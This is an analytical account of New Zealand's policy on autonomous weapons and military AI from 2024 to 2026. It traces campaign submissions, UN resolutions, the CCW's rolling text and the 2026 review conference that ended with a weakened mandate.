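They disagreed much more about software that proposes targets for people to approve. The campaign cited Israel's use of such systems in Gaza, including Lavender, and argued that these systems had made possible the "indiscriminate slaughter of civilians". It wanted a treaty to cover systems that automate significant decisions, including generating targets, as well as weapons that attack without further human action.

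The campaign also argued that machines already appeared to have crossed the "moral line" of targeting humans autonomously. Its Gaza example does not quite show this, because the campaign described the systems as suggesting targets but defined a fully autonomous weapon as one with no human involvement after activation. The example better supports its proposal to widen the treaty. If officers approve a computer's suggestions without checking them, a treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would leave out much of the harm that worries campaigners.

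The government did not mention Gaza or systems that only suggest targets. It warned that biased data in algorithms used to select targets could lead to violations of the law, but it sought prohibitions and regulations only for autonomous weapons. Target-suggestion software would come under the American declaration, which covers military AI in general and includes the commitment to train people against automation bias. In effect, New Zealand supported binding rules for autonomous weapons but, so far, only voluntary ones for the systems the campaign described in Gaza. A treaty covering both would have been harder to negotiate, since states could not yet agree even on a definition of autonomous weapons.

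### Police, voluntary rules and the choice of forum

The campaign wanted the rules to apply to "all coercive agencies of the state", including police, border guards and prisons. The ministry foresaw that police "in some countries" would acquire autonomous weapons and that authoritarian governments could use them against minorities, but it tied its proposed ban to international humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. It raised human rights law as a concern without proposing a specific rule for policing. Austria, by contrast, told the Secretary-General that a treaty should draw on human rights law because people were highly likely to use the weapons outside armed conflict.

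The government supported voluntary guidelines, declarations and norms as steps towards a treaty or as practical tools for implementing one. The campaign did not discuss them in its 2024 submission. It had warned in 2021 that states could use them to delay a treaty, and in 2025 Peace Movement Aotearoa criticised the American declaration.

The campaign wanted negotiations to begin "without any further delay" in a forum "free from the threat of veto", with UN agencies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations as active participants. These conditions ruled out the CCW in practice, though the campaign did not name the General Assembly as the alternative. The government intended to stay in the CCW talks in Geneva while also supporting discussion in the Assembly.

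New Zealand was also cautious about timing. It wanted a treaty but set no date for starting or finishing one. It wrote that it "takes note" of the joint call by the Secretary-General and the Red Cross for a treaty by 2026, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a proposal without endorsing it. Austria wrote that it "strongly supports" the call and that 2026 was an appropriate target.

The government was more forceful about who should take part in the discussions. The ministry warned that civil society and international organisations had recently lost some of their practical access to CCW discussions, a trend that "needs to be halted and reversed". It argued that past restrictions on conventional weapons had often come about only after such groups supplied new evidence and arguments.

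At home, however, the government soon gave outside experts less of a role. In July 2024 RNZ (2024) reported that the ministry had paused meetings of the working group on autonomous weapons it had set up in 2022. The group, which MFAT described as a way for officials to test their views, brought together officials, including from the Defence Force and the police, and up to eight people from industry, academia, civil society and Māori communities. It was meant to hold four one-day meetings a year. The ministry said the pause did not signal a lower priority for autonomous weapons, while McClay blamed the "disappointing lack of international progress".

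This was a weak reason, because outside advice can be as useful when talks are stuck as when they are moving. MFAT's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024 2026* had also been more positive, counting the talks on autonomous weapons among the few exceptions to a "comparatively bleak" 2023.

### The Secretary-General's report and resolution 79/62

Secretary-General António Guterres released his report on 6 August. It contained the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The summary covered only the views of states, and the civil society submissions were in an annex. The campaign's case was therefore on the UN record, but diplomats who read only the summary would not have seen it.

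In his conclusions, Guterres used language much like the campaign's, calling machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant" and their autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". But the treaty he proposed was closer to New Zealand's. It would prohibit systems that operate with no human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and regulate the rest. He repeated his 2026 deadline, which New Zealand had not adopted.

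The summary also suggests that fewer governments supported the campaign's central proposal than the two-tier approach, so the campaign had to persuade other governments as well as New Zealand's. The UN General Assembly document records that "many" states supported the two-tier approach, while "several" called for a ban on systems designed to target people directly.

Guterres encouraged the Assembly to continue its work and suggested that states hold informal consultations. Austria again led a resolution, 79/62, which set up open consultations in New York in 2025. *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly*, by the Australian organisation SafeGround, reported that 161 states voted in favour in the First Committee on 5 November. SafeGround welcomed the choice of New York because Pacific countries have better representation there than in the CCW. The full Assembly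 adopted the resolution in December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. That was 14 more votes in favour than the first resolution received.

Kate de Boer, an adviser in New Zealand's delegation, told the First Committee that New Zealand was "pleased to be a main sponsor". She argued that the risks of these weapons deserved the attention of the whole UN membership. On 13 November Lucy Duncan, New Zealand's ambassador in Geneva, told the CCW's annual meeting that New Zealand had "again supported" Austria's resolution (MFAT, *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional*, 2024). She described the New York consultations as complementary to the Group's work. Neither speech shows how New Zealand voted in the full Assembly the next month, but as a main sponsor it is very unlikely to have opposed the resolution.

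Stop Killer Robots (2024) had urged all states to vote for the resolution. The New Zealand campaign does not appear to have made a separate public appeal to its own government. The government had supported Austria's efforts at the UN since 2022 and probably needed little persuading.

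## From the New York consultations to the Geneva review conference, 2025 and 2026

On 11 April 2025 Peace Movement Aotearoa and the New Zealand campaign asked the UN Secretary-General for a treaty that would cover military artificial intelligence as well as autonomous weapons. They were answering a request for views under General Assembly resolution 79/239, which concerns military AI and is separate from Austria's series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The campaign had been widening its focus towards military AI since 2023.

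In its 2024 submission, the campaign had already asked for a treaty that covered software for generating targets. In 2025 it described a range of harmful uses, from software that advises officers on targets, to algorithms that compile target lists, to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It wanted rules for all of these and for systems that automate decisions about deploying forces.

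It is less clear how much of this the campaign wanted to ban. It described its ethical aim as preventing attacks on people by "any system utilising digital code and/or sensors". Taken literally, that would rule out many guided missiles and armed drones, including drones that a soldier flies by remote control. The campaign went on to propose narrower rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and require human control of other systems.

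### Closer ties with Australia and the United States

The campaign also made a new argument about New Zealand's military partners. It said that autonomous weapons and military AI spread when countries without them move "from interoperability to integration" with the forces of countries that have them. Integrated forces not only work alongside each other but come to depend on the same systems and ways of fighting.

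The campaign pointed to the Defence Capability Plan, which the government had released that week. It said that New Zealand's wish to be a "force multiplier with enhanced lethality" involved closer integration with the Australian and American militaries, and it saw the US-led Political Declaration as part of the same process. It wrote that New Zealand had endorsed the declaration "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine", and that the countries promoting "responsible" military AI were doing so to undermine the push for a treaty.

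The campaign gave no source for its claim about New Zealand's motive. The January 2024 briefing to ministers partly supports the claim, since officials mentioned interoperability with security partners. But wanting to be able to work alongside American forces is a weaker motive than wanting to comply with American doctrine, and neither shows that the government had become less supportive of a treaty.

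The government's submission that month, MFAT's *New Zealand* (2025), was much more positive about military AI. The ministry listed speed, efficiency and accuracy among the benefits, and wrote that the Defence Force "intends to pursue the opportunities" and to stay interoperable with its partners. It gave intelligence, planning, logistics, navigation and communication as examples of current military uses, but did not mention choosing targets, the use that most worried the campaign.

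MFAT sees voluntary initiatives as interim steps. That view is at least coherent for autonomous weapons, because the government has said what binding rules it wants. It is harder to apply to the rest of military AI, where the government asked only for discussions on "developing and agreeing norms" and proposed no treaty to follow them. The government was firmer about nuclear weapons, calling "meaningful human control" over them essential, though it had not adopted that phrase for autonomous weapons.

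New Zealand's delegations mostly did not move towards the Australian and American positions on autonomous weapons. Such a move would be expected if military ties were pulling the country away from a treaty.

### Two days in New York

The consultations ordered by General Assembly resolution 79/62 took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*, 96 states took part in what was the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. Delegates spent more time on human rights, policing and borders than they had in Geneva. The New Zealand campaign had raised these issues in both its submissions. According to Acheson's *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS* (2025), Malawi warned that algorithms in these weapons could drive killing based on skin colour, gender or race.

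Some states opposed holding such talks in New York. Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that a process outside the Group of Governmental Experts "would take us backwards rather than forwards". The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea also objected to a parallel process. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Britain and Canada among the 21 states, but not New Zealand. New Zealand therefore differed on the choice of forum from its four closest military partners, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Its position was consistent with its statement the previous November that the consultations would complement the Geneva talks.

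New Zealand was not very active at the meeting, though. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists it once, among the states that spoke after a briefing by the chair of the Geneva talks. Austria appears seven times and Kiribati three. Stop Killer Robots named ten of its member organisations that spoke, including the Sri Lankan national campaign but not the New Zealand one.

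### The rolling text

In Geneva, meanwhile, the Group was working on a "rolling text", a draft of what an instrument might contain. The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it from session to session. Members had agreed that no part would count as agreed until they had reached consensus on the whole text.

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which is close to the campaigners' own definition.

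This definition helps separate autonomous weapons from drones in general. If a soldier watches a video feed, picks a target and steers the drone into it, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it flew itself to the area. But a drone that searches an area after launch and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile is an autonomous weapon. The same aircraft might do both, depending on its software, so a purchase announcement may not show which kind a country is buying. New Zealand could buy remotely piloted drones, or use AI for the purposes the ministry listed, without contradicting its policy on autonomous weapons.

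New Zealand took its clearest step of these two years at the Group's September 2025 session, when it and 41 other states backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The 42 states considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin them within the CCW. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States did not join. France, Germany and seven other states did, although they had also signed the Australian-led statement in May. They had objected to negotiating in New York but were willing to negotiate in Geneva.

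The draft suited New Zealand's policy well because it took the same two-tier approach, but it was further from what the New Zealand campaign wanted. The joint statement endorsed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for interpretation than the campaigners' standard. Stop Killer Robots later complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that states had not addressed weapons that target people. Because the CCW deals with armed conflict, its rules would not apply to police or border guards.

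The 42 states also called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying whether it should be legally binding. This wording may have attracted more signatures, but the unresolved question caused the most trouble a year later.

### Two more votes

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted Austria's third resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists New Zealand, Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu among 30 co-sponsors. The list includes none of New Zealand's four closest military partners.

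Two weeks earlier, in MFAT's *Cluster statement* (2025), the ministry's Kate de Boer had again described New Zealand as a "main sponsor". She praised the "positive progress" of the Geneva talks and called for "effective multilateral rules and limits". She did not use the word "binding", which John Borrie had used in 2023. The omission is weak evidence of a policy change, because she had three minutes and spent most of them on landmines, cluster munitions and other subjects, and the ministry's policy page still calls for binding prohibitions and regulation.

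The resolution called on the CCW's members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation" and encouraged further exchanges, but it did not order another round of consultations in New York. The global campaign had asked for a second meeting and a resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026, so it found the result "extremely disappointing". As a main sponsor, New Zealand shared responsibility for the cautious wording. The sponsors were trying to support the Geneva talks without prejudging them.

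The 2026 resolution won more support, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. New Zealand had sponsored all three earlier resolutions and very probably voted for this one. The First Committee totals over the four years were 164, 161, 156 and 163, so support was broad from the start and has hardly changed. The first three totals exaggerate support for a treaty, because governments that resisted one could vote for resolutions that did not demand it.

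### The last sessions of the Group

New Zealand had little chance to press its case at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and members skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The states behind Brazil's statement submitted it as a working paper instead, by then on behalf of 44 countries.

Support for negotiating on the draft grew quickly in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the global campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, counted 46 supporters at the end of 2025 and 76 by early September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Many joined in March, when the African members made a joint statement. The total includes New Zealand because it signed the September 2025 statement.

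Support for a legally binding instrument was weaker among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March session. Thirteen supported one, eight did not, and five had taken no position. Automated Decision Research does not name New Zealand among the most active states. MFAT lists its working group's meetings as "currently paused", but there is no sign that the pause changed the delegation's position.

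The Group's chair told a preparatory meeting that members had finished their work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a final report by consensus (UN transcript, 2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed. That is roughly the CCW's entire membership, so the figure mostly reflects the consensus rule and does not mean that 128 countries wanted a treaty.

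The report was also weaker than the draft the 76 states had supported. The United States and Russia had gradually weakened that draft, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an article for the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*.

### The review conference

The Group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's members had to decide at their review conference in Geneva what to do next. The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November but continued until early on 21 November. The global campaign wanted members to start negotiations on a binding protocol and finish within a year. In its August briefing, it argued that further discussion in search of consensus was "not enough".

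New Zealand held a general election on 7 November, nine days before the conference opened. By convention, its government avoids major new policy decisions between an election and the formation of the next government, so its delegates probably worked from the existing policy.

The conference began badly on Monday, when Russia blocked the agenda. Members then took up a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. After that, the majority gave ground repeatedly to keep Russia and the United States on board. Løvold gives this sequence:

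| Time | What members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
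| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening the whole proposal was in doubt because it was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The term "framework protocol" confused delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention with separate protocols for particular weapons. Delegates heard in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations.

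Løvold is openly sympathetic to a treaty, and his account of the later drafts is second-hand because they come from a closed meeting. News agencies reported much the same result. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, said that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) likewise reported that members had left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

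Losing the word "negotiate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. That mandate specified a convention, though, while the CCW's members agreed only on an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. They also removed any commitment that it would prohibit anything. They kept the requirement for consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text again.

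This was a poor result for New Zealand because the final wording guaranteed nothing that its 2021 policy sought. Løvold does not mention New Zealand, but given its policy and record of sponsorship, it was very likely one of the 98 states. Any of those states could also have blocked the weak text, since the decision needed consensus, but none did. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The agreed text kept the military powers in the talks and set a two-year target, whereas a collapse would have left the CCW with no mandate on the subject.

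The treaty's supporters had another option within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the other members for their views. If a majority agrees, which Stop Killer Robots put at 65 or more members, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Seventy members had already supported negotiations on the rolling text, enough for a majority by that count. But they had not said they would start negotiations over American and Russian objections, and some of the European members among them had resisted even a parallel discussion in New York. New Zealand's policy of staying open to different forums would allow it to support an Article 8 proposal.

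The New Zealand campaign does not appear to have published a response to the conference. But the outcome strengthens its 2021 argument that New Zealand should not wait for a treaty before passing its own law, because five years later the CCW's members had still not agreed to begin negotiations.
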